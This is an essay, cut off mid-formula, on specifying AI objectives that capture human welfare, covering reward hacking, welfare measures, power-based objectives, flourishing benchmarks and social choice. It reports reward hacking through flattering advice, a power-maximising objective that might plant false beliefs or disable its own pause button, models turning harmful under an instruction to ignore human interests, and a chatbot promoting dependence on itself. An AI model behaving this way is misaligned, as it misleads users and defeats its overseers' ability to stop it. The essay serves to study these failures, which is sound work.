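# Specifying objectives that capture human welfare for AI systems

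## What has to be specified and why it is hard

An AI system's objective is a statement of what its developers want it to achieve, in a form a machine can use, such as a formula, a learned score or a written text. A chess program's objective is easy to write because the rules of chess define winning. The task is much harder for a system that advises people or acts on their behalf, because its objective has to capture their welfare, meaning how well each person's life goes for that person. Theories differ on what welfare consists of, and nobody has produced a complete account of it. Specifying objectives that capture human welfare means trying to get close enough to such an account for a machine to use, and arranging some protection where the account falls short. The work draws on moral philosophy and economics for what welfare is and how to weigh one person's against another's, and on machine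 learning for what happens when a system optimises the resulting objective.

### The basic terms in one case

Suppose a company builds an assistant that people consult about health, money and relationships. One user describes tightness in her chest, another asks whether to put his savings into a friend's restaurant, and a third wonders whether to leave her husband. The company wants these people to be better off for having asked, but it cannot compute whether they are, because nobody can observe at the end of a conversation whether the user's life has improved. The restaurant, for example, might fail only after two years.

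So the company picks something it can measure, such as the rating a user gives the answer. The rating is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what the designers care about. A training process turns the proxy into a reward, a number it assigns to each answer the assistant tries. It then adjusts the assistant's policy, the rule for choosing answers (in practice, a trained model), so that high-scoring kinds of answer become more likely.

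Optimisation pressure is how hard the system searches for high-scoring outputs. An editor who sends whichever of two sensible drafts users would rate higher applies very little, and the proxy probably does no harm. Long training applies a great deal, and the policy may then drift towards answers that people rate highly for reasons unconnected with their welfare, such as praise for the restaurant plan, a soothing reading of the chest pain, or agreement with the only side of the marriage that the assistant has heard. Ratings go up while the users do worse. Researchers call this reward hacking, and it requires no malice or malfunction, since the training process has done what its designers set it to do.

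The company therefore needs an objective that tracks welfare closely enough that raising the score also raises welfare. Because some harmful answers will still score well, it may also want a consequence check, which predicts what an answer would lead to and blocks or revises the answer if the predicted outcome is harmful. The component that makes the prediction is a world model. In the restaurant case, the check would have to predict that encouragement would lead the user to hand over money he needs for his retirement.

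The second part does not free the company from the first, because a check needs a standard of harm, and any such standard partly defines welfare. Recognising a ruined retirement is probably easier than ranking all the good ways to live, but this only reduces the difficulty.

### Why the statement stays incomplete

The worry predates most of the technology. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Norbert Wiener (1960), the mathematician who wrote *Cybernetics*, compared automatic machines with the literal-minded magic of folk tales. In W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", a man wishes on a talisman for £200 and soon receives exactly that sum as compensation from the factory whose machinery has killed his son. Wiener expected the same kind of outcome in reality whenever two agencies foreign to each other work together and one has not fully told the other its purpose. His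 industrial example is a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, which can bankrupt its owner with unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

People often cite Wiener's warning without its condition. He was writing about machines whose operation we cannot efficiently interfere with once we have started them, because they act too fast and irrevocably for us to gather the facts in time. With such a machine, he wrote, we had better be sure that we have put into it "the purpose which we really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it". The condition applies to an advice assistant even though anyone can switch it off. As Wiener pointed out, being able to switch a machine off is of little use without knowing when to do it. With an assistant, we may find out too late, because by the time the first restaurants close, it may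 have given the same advice to a great many other people.

Wiener left open how much of our purpose a machine would need. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, has argued since the 2000s that it would need nearly all of it. In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, Yudkowsky (2007) imagines a device that makes any outcome you can describe to it more probable. Your elderly mother is inside a burning building, and you set the device to increase her distance from the building's centre. The gas main explodes and throws her body into the air. You add a condition against explosions, and she falls from a second-storey window and breaks her neck. Each new condition rules out one bad outcome but leaves others possible. You also wanted her alive and unburned, preferably not terrified, and the family dog safe too if that did not require too great a sacrifice. A human rescuer who shares your values does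 not need to be told any of this, because plans with such results would not occur to them. Yudkowsky concludes that there is "no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality".

The story also shows where the idea of a consequence check comes from. You would reject a plan to blow up a building with your mother inside because you foresee that she would die, not because you have memorised a rule against it. A consequence check tries to give a machine the same ability to foresee outcomes and reject plans because of them, in place of an endless list of forbidden plans.

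Yudkowsky's claim has several parts, and a reader can accept some and doubt others. *Complexity of value*, a wiki entry he wrote with others, describes value as intrinsically complex, meaning that what we want consists of many independent facts that no simple rule generates. A machine asked for "worthwhile happiness" may offer a brain with a wire in its pleasure centre. If we rule that out, it may offer a person living in a convincing simulation, and we then have to explain that we want people's friendships to be real. The entry also describes value as incompressible, meaning that attempts to reduce it to one principle, such as Bentham's principle of pleasure, fail. Fragility is the further claim that a slightly wrong description of value can lose all of it. If an exact specification of worthwhile happiness took 1,000 bytes, a system with 950 of them might produce none of the value, rather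 than the 95 per cent one would naively expect.

*Value is Fragile* (Yudkowsky, 2009) illustrates fragility with examples of minds that lack a single human value. A mind with almost all human values but no sense of boredom might replay one excellent experience for ever. A mind that cared about the feeling of discovery, but not about whether it had discovered anything, would fill its time with illusions. Yudkowsky says that more than one value is critical in this way, though not every value is.

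These are thought experiments about very powerful optimisers, and the case for them rests on plausibility. The wiki entry acknowledges that no central demonstration shows that every simple proposal must fail. Grace (2019), in *But exactly how complex and fragile*, restates the traditional argument that it is hard to write down the future we want, and that getting it even a little wrong makes most futures that fit the description worthless. She presents the post as an account of her own confusions about this argument. The doubtful step is the claim that small errors do so much damage. Knowing that a description of welfare is long does not tell us how much harm an error in it would do, and formal results on that question depend on what exactly the objective leaves out.

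*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) illustrates the complexity of human values with an everyday choice, shopping. A buyer cares about price, safety, looks, reliability, sustainability, the effort of getting the product home, and other criteria, with no natural end to the list. Even if the list stopped at 24 criteria, someone would still have to score elegance as a number and decide whether sustainability counts three times as much as safety or one and a half times, and the criteria may not combine by simple addition. We also rely on most of our criteria without knowing it, so we cannot write them down on request.

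Language models complicate this picture because they learn much that nobody spelled out for them. Heylighen holds that they absorb human values along with knowledge from the text that people produce. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Barnett (2023) asked whether Yudkowsky and his colleagues should now think alignment easier than they had expected, since GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, seemed to follow directions and keep within moral constraints fairly well. Yudkowsky answered in a May 2024 note at the head of *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* that his point was about how much one has to get a system to value, and that he never meant that machines would fail to understand human values.

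That distinction seems right, and it applies to ordinary systems. The assistant may be able to explain why nobody should put their retirement savings into a restaurant, and still have a policy of praising the plan because training rewarded praise. The complexity thesis, as the wiki words it, concerns a system that has to be complete without looking further at humans. Systems that learn from people don't need a hand-written list, but their developers still have to connect what the systems have learned to what they optimise.

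### The comparison with contracts

Economists and lawyers have faced a version of this problem for decades. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares a reward function, which assigns a value to every action in every state of the world, with a complete contingent contract, an enforceable agreement that fixes the agent's reward for every action in every state. Such a contract would align the agent with the person who hires her, but people almost never manage to write one. An agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 looks complete, yet neither party means it to require delivery after a hurricane has destroyed the crop, or payment for rotten peas.

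Some gaps in contracts arise because nobody can think of every circumstance, or because thinking and drafting cost more than they save. Others concern facts that a court could not verify. Parties also leave gaps on purpose when they expect to know more later. Each has a counterpart in reward design: side effects that nobody foresaw, engineering costs, goals that no known training technique can implement, and plans to revise the reward after release. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that misspecified rewards are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable", so the sensible aim is a good incomplete objective. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (Stańczak, Meade and colleagues, 2025) extends the comparison to language models, with the developer or user as the employer. It gives the ordinary term "no harmful bias" as an example of a gap, because what counts as harmful,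 or as bias, depends on the context.

Human contracts work anyway because law and custom supply the terms they leave out. A woman paid for each box she carries across a room will walk around a vase in her path, although her contract does not mention vases. If she broke it, she might have to pay for it, lose the job, or feel ashamed. A robot rewarded for moving boxes has no law or custom to draw on, and a general penalty for disturbing things would not replace them, because the importance of the vase depends on the situation. If the boxes hold medical equipment for trauma patients, nobody cares about the vase, unless perhaps it is sacred to the patients. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that any robust solution will similarly have to draw on norms outside the reward. They do not mean loading one community's norms into the machine, which they think is as impossible as writing the complete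 contract.

The comparison is imperfect because an employee has interests of her own, which her pay must bring into line, while a machine's goal comes from its designer and so ought to involve no conflict. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield answer that a conflict appears as soon as the stated reward and the human value diverge, because the system then does well on the reward at the expense of the value. They also draw a practical lesson from the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, who argued that a school may do better to pay teachers a fixed salary than to pay them by test scores, because strong incentives for the measurable part of a job draw effort away from the rest. By the same reasoning, rewarding the assistant less strongly for high ratings may sometimes serve users better, even though the ratings carry information.

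### Three specification problems

*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) distinguishes normative, epistemic and dynamic problems within "what we want". The discussion so far has treated "what we want" as one fixed thing that is merely hard to put into words.

The normative problem is deciding what the target should be. Großmann cites a list by the philosopher Iason Gabriel: instructions, intentions, preferences, interests and values. In practice, these soon conflict. Suppose the man with the savings asks for a letter to his bank. His instruction is to write the letter. His intention is to help a friend and earn something by it, and he may prefer the friendship to the money. His interest probably lies in keeping enough to live on when he is old, and if half the savings belong to his wife, values beyond his own wishes are at stake. An assistant that serves one of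 these targets perfectly can fail another, and its developers cannot learn which one they should choose from data about the man, however much they collect. People also disagree with one another, so the choice is partly about whose view counts.

The epistemic problem is finding out the relevant facts. Developers need to know what people want, for which behaviour is incomplete evidence, and what effects actions will have. Großmann describes an AI system that helps a pharmaceutical company to optimise a protein interaction. Given current knowledge, the work may be harmless. If a new pathogen later turns out to rely on a closely related interaction, the same assistance could help to cause harm. The relevant fact may have been unknown when the system gave its help, or may not yet have been true. In the case of the woman with the chest pain, more ordinary ignorance is enough to cause the problem.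 Stańczak and colleagues mention a model that suggests a diagnosis without the patient's full medical history. A consequence check addresses the need to know what actions will cause, but the accuracy of its predictions limits how well it works.

The standards an AI system is meant to meet change over time. Employers who once thought remote work unprofessional now accept it in many industries, and a model trained mainly on older text could keep repeating the old view. Großmann considers it a more serious problem that AI systems may cause such changes themselves, which he calls performative target shift. If enough people ask the same assistant about their marriages, its advice may change what they expect of marriage, and they will then rate its later advice by those expectations. Rising ratings would then be poor evidence that anyone's life had improved.

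From this, and from other arguments about verification and social effects, Großmann concludes that nobody can solve alignment once and for all. He accepts that developers can achieve narrow, well-specified objectives under restricted conditions. Nothing in the three problems prevents a designer from choosing a target, stating it openly and revising it. But Großmann insists that the target be fixed in advance, because otherwise people can call almost any bad outcome "unintended" afterwards, and the word "misalignment" explains nothing. Similarly, it is fair to judge a consequence check only on what it could have predicted when the answer was given.

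### The order of the work

A designer has to begin with the normative problem, because every later measurement presupposes an answer to it. This means choosing a measure of welfare for one person, then a way to combine the welfare of people whose interests conflict. The designer then has a target to turn into a training signal. That signal will be a proxy, so the designer needs to understand how even a nearly correct objective fails under optimisation pressure, then test the proxy and limit how hard the system optimises it. Some harmful outputs will still get through, and the consequence check is meant to catch those. To build it, the designer must choose what the world model predicts and how far ahead. The designer must also decide which predicted harms justify a refusal and what alternative to compare them with, since refusing to discuss chest pain can hurt the user too. The next step is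 to measure how many harmful answers the check catches, how many harmless ones it blocks and how much it costs to run, and to look for ways a user, or the policy itself, could get a harmful answer past it.

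## Choosing a measure of welfare

Suppose a fourth person uses the assistant. She moved to a new city last year, knows few people there, and talks to the assistant most evenings. The assistant can keep the conversation going, which she enjoys, or encourage her to call an old friend. To decide which is better for her, the company needs a measure of her welfare, and every measure assumes some view of what welfare is.

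In *AI Alignment and Human Reward*, Butlin proposes testing a candidate measure by asking whether a life that scored very highly on it would be good for the person living it. The test suits AI because optimisation pushes scores towards their extremes. Minutes spent using an assistant, for example, fails the test because the highest score would go to someone who talked to the assistant all the time.

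### Pleasure, desire and the objective list

According to hedonism, a life goes well to the extent that it contains more pleasure than pain. The best-known objection comes from Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). Nozick imagined an Experience Machine that could give you any experiences you liked, such as writing a great novel or making a friend, while you floated in a tank. Many people would refuse to plug in, apparently because they want to do these things, not just feel as if they were doing them.

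Hedonists reply that people's refusal to enter Nozick's experience machine is poor evidence against hedonism, because they may distrust the machine or cling to the life they know. The philosopher Felipe De Brigard later asked people to imagine learning that their present life was a simulation, and many chose to stay in it. This weakens Nozick's argument but doesn't show that hedonism is right, since someone might stay out of attachment to the people she believes she knows. The case matters to designers of AI systems whichever side is right, and Butlin advises being wary of any target that gives high scores to simulated experience or direct brain stimulation.

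Desire theories identify welfare with getting what you want. They can easily explain what life in the experience machine lacks, because most of us want real friends. But people also want things that do them no good. Some desires have nothing to do with the person's own life. Derek Parfit imagined meeting a sick stranger on a train and wanting them to recover. He pointed out that if the stranger recovers years later and you never hear about it, your life doesn't go better. Other desires rest on mistakes, such as wanting to put your savings into a restaurant without knowing that it is about to fail.

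The usual reply is to count only the desires that people would have about their own lives if they were fully informed and thinking clearly. This helps the theory, but it is harder for a builder to use, because nobody can observe what an idealised version of the lonely user would want. Someone has to guess, and may bring in their own idea of a good life.

Objective-list theories specify which things are good for a person. Butlin summarises one such list, from the philosopher Guy Fletcher, which includes pleasure, happiness, aesthetic experience, friendship, virtue, knowledge, achievement and the development of abilities. The strongest objection is that a person may not care about some of these goods. If a contented hermit has no interest in friendship, it seems odd to insist that friendship would be good for him. One reply is to count a good only when the person also values or enjoys it. Another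 is to keep the list unchanged and point out that it also includes pleasure and rational agency, so forcing company on the hermit would deprive him of much that is good for him.

I don't expect a company to settle this dispute, and it may not need to. Butlin uses the list to check other targets, which a hedonist can accept because friendless and ignorant lives are rarely pleasant. One target he checks is the human reward function, meaning our innate disposition to treat things like food and company as rewarding. A life rich in those rewards would probably contain friendships and little physical suffering. It might also contain knowledge, since some psychologists hold that progress in learning is itself rewarding. The target therefore fits the list well, but it has the problem that brain stimulation might also produce a high-reward life. Humans may also have several reward functions, or none.

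### Preferences shaped by deprivation or habit

Amartya Sen, the economist and philosopher, raised a problem with using either desire or happiness as a measure of welfare. People who have lived with hardship for a long time often come to want only what seems possible. A woman whose family never let her go to school may not want an education, and may describe herself as content. Philosophers call such desires adaptive preferences. Jon Elster compared them to those of the fox in the fable, who decides that the grapes he cannot reach are sour.

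The lonely user's preferences could change in the same way. After two years of evenings with the assistant, she might no longer want company, and the assistant would then be serving a preference it had helped create. Her reports of how she feels might not reveal a problem either, if she had forgotten what having company was like.

Some preferences that have adapted to circumstances should still count. Someone who loses the use of his legs and takes up new pursuits has adapted, and it would be insulting to tell him that his contentment doesn't count. How much weight an adapted preference deserves seems to depend on whether the person would keep it if she had a real chance of something else. A builder can partly test this. If the lonely user speaks to friends regularly for a month and still prefers her evenings with the assistant, her preference deserves more weight than before.

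### What a builder can measure

Reported mood is the measure closest to hedonism. The company asks the user how she feels on a scale from 0 to 10, either once or at random moments through the day. A single report omits everything before and after it, so even someone who accepts hedonism would need many reports over a long period. Reported mood also omits anything that has not yet affected how she feels, such as a debt she has not noticed.

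Life satisfaction is a broader judgement, in which a person rates how satisfied she is with her life nowadays from 0 to 10. She weighs work, health and friends for herself, so the builder doesn't have to choose the weights. Her answer still leaves out facts she doesn't know, such as a husband's deceit, and losses she has got used to. Two people who both answer 6 may also mean different things by it.

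The WELLBY, short for wellbeing-adjusted life year, turns survey answers about life satisfaction into a quantity. One WELLBY is one point of life satisfaction for one person for one year, so raising someone from 5 to 7 for six months produces one WELLBY. The British Treasury has included the unit in its guidance on appraising public spending since 2021. The arithmetic assumes that a step from 2 to 3 is worth as much as a step from 7 to 8, which many people would dispute.

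Health economists use the quality-adjusted life year, or QALY, which is calculated by multiplying years of life by a weight for health. A weight of 1 means full health and 0 means being dead, so ten years at 0.7 equal 7 QALYs. The weights often come from asking people how much of their life they would give up to be free of a condition. QALYs would suit the case of the woman with the chest pain, but they would hardly reflect the lonely user's situation unless her loneliness made her anxious or ill.

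The capability approach, which Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum developed, measures what a person is able to do and be. For example, it would record whether she has friends she could call and the confidence to call them. This makes it less vulnerable to adaptive preferences, because a lost opportunity counts as a loss even if she has stopped minding. It omits how her life feels to her and what she does with her opportunities.

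Companies collect observed choices most cheaply, because every click and return visit is one. Economists infer what people prefer from what they choose, and Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, describe the form this inference usually takes in machine learning:

P(c) ∝ exp(β · E[U(c)])

Here P(c) is the probability that a person makes choice c, E[U(c)] is the utility she can expect from it, and β is how reliably she picks the better option. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and when β is large she almost always chooses what is best for her. Software can use the formula in reverse to estimate utilities from choices. If she chooses the assistant over the telephone nine times in ten, the software estimates that she gets more utility from the assistant.

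The formula allows for random slips, but people also err systematically. For instance, they put off things that feel daunting. A woman who keeps talking because she is putting off ringing a friend makes the same choices as one who prefers to talk. Richer models of human error help only to a degree. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann, who showed that even a preference for simple explanations cannot rule out that people are acting to satisfy their own preferences as little as possible. The builder therefore has to rely on something other than the choices to decide which ones to trust.

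Since each measure has gaps, one could combine several. Ruan, Teubner and Bremen (2026), in *Optimising for Flourishing*, pair survey questions with other records across six dimensions: physical, emotional, financial, relational, spiritual and planetary well-being. They do this partly because surveys are too slow and costly for organisations that adopt AI quickly. But the added records can be misleading. More visits to a support service may mean that people are in greater distress, or that help has become easier to get. Ruan and colleagues have not calibrated the weights on their dimensions or tested the framework in the field, and they warn against treating it as a ready-made reward function.

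### The lonely user in numbers

Here are invented figures for the two ways the assistant could behave. The last row assumes it behaves the same way all year.

| Measure | Keep her talking | Encourage the call |
|---|---|---|
| Mood tonight (0–10) | 8 | 6 |
| Minutes of use tonight | 90 | 20 |
| Average life satisfaction over the next year (0–10) | 5.5 | 6.0 |

Keeping the user talking scores higher on both her mood tonight and minutes of use. The call scores higher on life satisfaction, by half a point for one person for one year, which is 0.5 WELLBY. A company that tracked only what it could measure by midnight would train its assistant to keep her talking, which is the worse option, and two seemingly independent measures would seem to confirm that decision.

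The case does not refute hedonism. Two extra points of mood on a single day raise her average for the year by only about 0.005 of a point, and it would take about 91 such days to make up half a point. If the conversations lifted her mood by two points every day and nothing else in her life suffered, a hedonist would have reason to favour them. A hedonist therefore needs to know her mood over the year, and her mood tonight is only a proxy for that.

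Some evidence suggests that a person's welfare tonight can conflict with their welfare next year. Ruan and colleagues describe an experiment by Ibrahim and others (2026), who assigned people to more or less sycophantic chatbots for three weeks. Those with the more sycophantic chatbots ended up less satisfied with meeting people in person and were more likely to go back to the chatbot. But three weeks is far short of a year, and Ruan and colleagues found few other studies of how AI affects people's relationships.

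The company could get the yearly figure from a randomised trial. If users' life-satisfaction scores have a standard deviation of 2 points, a common rule of thumb gives about 256 people per group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of half a point, and about 6,400 per group for a tenth of a point. A large company can run a trial that size occasionally, but not for every change to the assistant.

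For this product, life satisfaction over a year seems the best main measure, because it lets users judge their own lives and a year is long enough for loneliness to show. I would add separate questions about friendships and health to catch losses that people have got used to. I would not reward a user's mood tonight or minutes of use without evidence that they correlate with life satisfaction over the year.

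### Measuring power instead of welfare

Some researchers would rather avoid measuring welfare. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, propose that an AI system should increase people's ability to reach whatever goals they might have, without trying to learn which goals they have. They argue that preferences change, that the same behaviour can fit different preferences, and that predictions of preferences are always uncertain. They also think it is difficult to compile the list of fundamental capabilities that a capability approach requires.

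Their system needs a world model. A possible goal is a set of states of the world that a person might want to bring about, such as spending Saturday with a friend. For each goal g, the system estimates V(s,g), the probability that the person would reach it from the present state s if she tried. The estimate allows for her habits, her mistakes, what she knows and what other people are likely to do. Her power is then

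W(s) = log₂ Σ V(s,g)^ζ

where the sum runs over all her possible goals. If she can reach two goals with certainty, the sum is 2 and her power is 1 bit, and four certain goals give 2 bits. The exponent ζ (zeta) is greater than 1, so that unreliable prospects count for less. With ζ = 2, four goals that she could each reach half the time contribute a quarter each, which makes a sum of 1 and a power of 0 bits. The system adds up power over time and across people, with extra weight on those who have little. It also maximises softly, meaning that it favours better actions without always taking the one with the highest score, because the metric may omit something important.

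Several sensible behaviours follow from the formula. A person who faces too many options makes mistakes, so the best number to offer is roughly (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1), where β is again how reliably she chooses. With ζ = 2, that is about 6 options for β = 2 and 19 for β = 3. The system would also ask for confirmation. In a minimal model with a human error rate of 10 per cent, it asks twice before it obeys.

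Heitzig and Potham tested the objective in a small grid world, where a locked door separated a simulated human from her goal. The robot did not know the goal. In all five training runs it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of her way. This shows that the objective can produce helpful behaviour in a toy setting, but it is very little evidence of how the objective would work in an assistant that talks to millions of people.

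Heitzig and Potham also identified behaviour that most people would not want. The system might give people false beliefs about one another if true beliefs would leave them with less power, and it might disable its own pause button if it judged itself very helpful. Heitzig and Potham say it is unclear whether such effects are undesirable, since the system would produce them only when they raise total human power. That defence seems weak to me because it assumes the metric is right, which is the point in doubt. They also call for thorough independent attempts to make the approach fail.

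An advantage of the objective for the lonely user is that it doesn't depend on what she wants, so shrunken preferences can't distort it. But it gives value to her being able to see her friends, whether or not she ever does. It also counts all goals equally, so a hundred trivial Saturday activities can outweigh one friend unless whoever draws up the set of goals prevents this. An assistant that is always available is also a means to many goals, so the objective doesn't by itself discourage dependence on it. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that this would need an addition, such as making the system assume a small chance that it will start to act at random. Friends would then be worth more because she could fall back on them if that happened.

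### Standards for a role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object to preferences as a target on broader grounds. They use "preferentist" to describe the assumptions that people roughly maximise the satisfaction of their preferences, that rational agents maximise expected utility, and that an AI system should satisfy one person's preferences or the aggregate of many people's. They argue that people construct preferences from reasons and values, and that these values may not share a common scale. The lonely user may be unable to rank her new career against the friends she left behind, but a utility function has to rank them. Expected utility theory also provides no basis for judging which preferences are acceptable.

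They would instead align each system with norms that suit its social role and are negotiated by everyone with a stake. A general assistant would be aligned with the ideal of a good assistant. It might mention the friend, accept the user's answer, and never make her feel guilty for ending a conversation. A reviewer can check all of this in tonight's transcript.

I doubt this removes the need for a measure of welfare. If assistants that followed the agreed norms left their users lonelier, we would say the norms were wrong, but we would need some measure of welfare to detect the harm. People also disagree about what a good assistant does, and a company that sells conversation has an interest in the answer. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues present their proposal as a research agenda rather than a decisive argument, and it works better as a supplement to welfare measurement than as a replacement. A developer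 could use welfare studies to choose the norms, then judge individual conversations by them.

### Tests of AI systems for flourishing

Several groups have built tests that apply standards of this sort to a model's answers. *Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing* (Hilliard, Jagadeesh and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Flourishing AI Benchmark, which has 1,229 questions on character, relationships, happiness, meaning, health, finances and faith. More than three-quarters have a fixed correct answer, and many come from existing exams in subjects such as anatomy and philosophy. The rest ask for advice, for example on how to tell if you are isolating yourself too much. A language model grades the advice, playing an expert in each of these areas.

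The overall score is the geometric mean of the seven dimension scores, which is the seventh root of their product. This penalises imbalance. Scores of 90 and 30, for example, have an ordinary average of 60 but a geometric mean of 52. OpenAI's o3 scored highest of the 28 models, at 72, short of a target of 90 that Hilliard and colleagues call somewhat arbitrary. Its weakest dimension was faith, at 43, and without that dimension its overall score would have been about 78.

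Whether faith belongs in the score depends on one's theory of welfare. The other six dimensions come from Tyler VanderWeele at Harvard, who regards religious community as a pathway to flourishing rather than a part of it. Hilliard and colleagues added faith partly because of research by the Barna Group, which studies faith and culture. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence Through a Christian Understanding of Human Flourishing* (2026) makes the choice of standard explicit in its title.

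The benchmark has other limitations. A model can answer questions about anatomy correctly without being able to improve anyone's health. On the fixed-answer questions about character, GPT-4o mini scored 6 per cent, far below the 25 per cent expected from guessing among four options, so something other than moral ignorance probably lowered the score. The rubric gives the same minimum score to a harmful answer and to a useless one that merely defers, although sending someone with chest pain straight to a doctor may be the best advice. Hilliard and colleagues ran each model once, on single questions, and had not compared the automated grades with human ones. They acknowledge that it would take a longitudinal study to find out whether the advice helps people flourish.

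HumaneBench, from the organisation Building Humane Technology, tests how firmly a model keeps to good behaviour in 800 situations, including teenage worries about body image and pressure in unhealthy relationships. Digital Watch's *AI models face new test on safeguarding human well-being* reports that the developers tested 15 models under three conditions. Most behaved acceptably by default, as Rumage (2025) also reports in *Are Chatbots Acting In Our Best Interest?*, but 67 per cent began to act harmfully after a simple instruction to ignore human interests. According to ForkLog, a news site, only GPT-5, GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.1 continued to behave well under this pressure. A company may therefore learn little from a good default score about how its assistant will behave once another business builds it into a product and gives it new instructions.

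*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) is the largest and most recent test so far. It turns 26 benchmarks, including the two above, into 809 criteria, each describing a helpful behaviour that a model should show or a harmful one that it should avoid. A language model plays a teenage or adult user for up to six turns and tries to make the tested model fail, and another language model judges the transcript. Across ten current models and 48,540 conversations, the models showed the helpful behaviour 68.7 per cent of the time but avoided the harmful behaviour only 53.1 per cent of the time. The models differed much more in avoiding harm (29.8 to 68.4 per cent) than in being helpful (59.2 to 75.1 per cent).

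Some of the results bear on the lonely user. In 56 of the 60 relevant conversations (93.3 per cent), the models coached users to set boundaries and confide in people they trust. But they avoided inviting the user to continue or come back in only one of the 60 conversations that tested for this (1.7 per cent). In one transcript, a user complained that her sister had answered her worries about work with unwanted advice. Gemini 3.7 Flash at first distinguished its replies from human understanding, but under pressure it described itself as a "much cleaner, more responsive outlet than a flawed human conversation".

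These failure rates were measured under deliberate pressure, and everyday rates may well be lower. Experts who rated a sample of the conversations for Archiwaranguprok and colleagues judged the pressure significant or extreme in 71 per cent of them. The criterion on returning users also seems strict, since a closing offer to talk again may be kind to someone in distress. Whether the offer harms her depends on what she does over the following months, which can't be observed with a simulated user.

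Archiwaranguprok and colleagues also checked the automated judge against 19 outside experts, whose majority verdict matched the judge's in 83.3 per cent of the cases they reviewed. The experts agreed with one another less often. On four HumaneBench criteria that several of them rated, two reviewers gave the same verdict 44 to 73 per cent of the time, depending on the criterion. With that much disagreement over what counts as humane behaviour in a transcript, a gap of two or three points between models is not a good reason to choose one over the other.

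## Combining the welfare of different people

The assistant's answer to the man with the restaurant plan also affects his wife, who owns half of the savings, and his friend, who needs the money to open the restaurant. Even if the company could measure exactly how each of the three would fare, it would have three numbers for every possible answer, while training requires a single reward. Someone has to decide whose numbers go into the reward and how to combine them.

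### Whose welfare counts

Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, distinguish direct alignment, in which a system pursues the goals of its operator (whoever creates, runs and controls it), from social alignment, in which its goals take account of everyone it affects. In one example, a developer called Mark builds a recommendation model to raise engagement on a social network. Engagement rises, but so does political polarisation, sharply, and Mark changes nothing. The system already does what its operator wants and the harm falls on other people, so better engineering would not help. Korinek and Balwit therefore look to laws, markets and social norms for much of the remedy.

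An AI assistant's operator can also have different goals from its user. The company may earn money when a lonely user spends long evenings with the assistant, even as she loses touch with her friends. Serving the user alone is easier to defend, since people expect an adviser to take their side, and few would confide in an assistant that gave their spouse's interests the same weight as their own. But a good financial adviser working for a husband would still refuse to help him secretly spend his wife's half of the savings.

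Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, describes a utilitarian vision in which AI should bring about the greatest happiness for people or sentient creatures over the long run, which would include animals and people not yet born. Neither group can rate an assistant's answers. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, suggest that small children and animals might need other people to represent them. If no one represents those who cannot rate answers, training on ratings counts their welfare only as far as the raters care about it. Future people pose a further problem because some decisions affect how many of them will exist. In those cases, adding up welfare favours larger populations, while averaging it does not.

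### Three people and three options

Here are invented scores for the savings decision. Each is the person's expected life satisfaction over the next ten years, from 0 to 10, allowing for the chance that the restaurant fails.

| Option | Husband | Friend | Wife | Sum | Product | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X: invest all the savings | 9 | 9 | 1 | **19** | 81 | 1 |
| Y: invest nothing | 5 | 5 | 5 | 15 | 125 | **5** |
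| Z: invest a small part | 7 | 7 | 4 | 18 | **196** | 4 |

No option is better than another for all three people, so the scores alone do not determine which is best. X has the highest sum of scores, Z has the highest product, and Y has the highest score for the worst-off person.

The sum counts a point of welfare equally, whoever gets it. Moving from Z to X lowers the wife's welfare by 3 points and raises the two men's by 4 in total, so the sum is higher in X. Adding the points also assumes that a point means the same on everyone's scale. If one of the wife's points stood for more than 1⅓ of the men's, the sum would be higher in Z.

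The product, which economists call Nash welfare, treats equal proportional changes as equally important. The move from Z to X raises each man's score by 29 per cent but cuts the wife's by 75 per cent, so the product falls. Doubling all of the wife's scores would double all three products and leave their order unchanged, so the scores do not need a common unit. They do need a meaningful zero, and the rule does not work if scores can be negative.

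Under the worst-off rule, no gain to better-off people can justify any loss to the worst-off person. The rule ranks Y above even an option that would give the men 10 each and the wife 4.9. People often associate the rule with John Rawls, although he applied it to the basic institutions of a society rather than to household decisions.

Economists cover the whole range of rules with one formula, the sum of w^(1−ε)/(1−ε) over everyone, where w is a person's welfare and ε (epsilon) is how much the chooser dislikes inequality. When ε = 0, this is the sum of welfare. When ε = 1, it becomes the sum of logarithms, which ranks options the same way as the product. As ε grows, it approaches the worst-off rule. With the scores above, X ranks first when ε is below about 0.23, Z when it is between about 0.23 and 5, and Y when it is higher. A company that is unsure how much inequality matters therefore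 has good reason to favour Z.

All of these rules ignore who owns the money. Gabriel describes rights as claims that cannot simply be added into a total. If the wife has a right to her half, the husband may not invest it without her consent, whatever the scores. Gabriel also warns that rights may be hard to guarantee in systems that learn by maximising a reward, a method that resembles utilitarianism in structure.

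### Harsanyi's argument for the sum

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved that some modest-looking conditions lead to a sum. Each person's preferences between risky prospects must satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory, so that a utility function represents them. Society's preferences between the same prospects must satisfy these axioms too. Finally, society must be indifferent whenever everyone is indifferent, and must prefer a prospect that somebody prefers and nobody opposes. Social welfare then has to take the form

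W = a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + aₙuₙ

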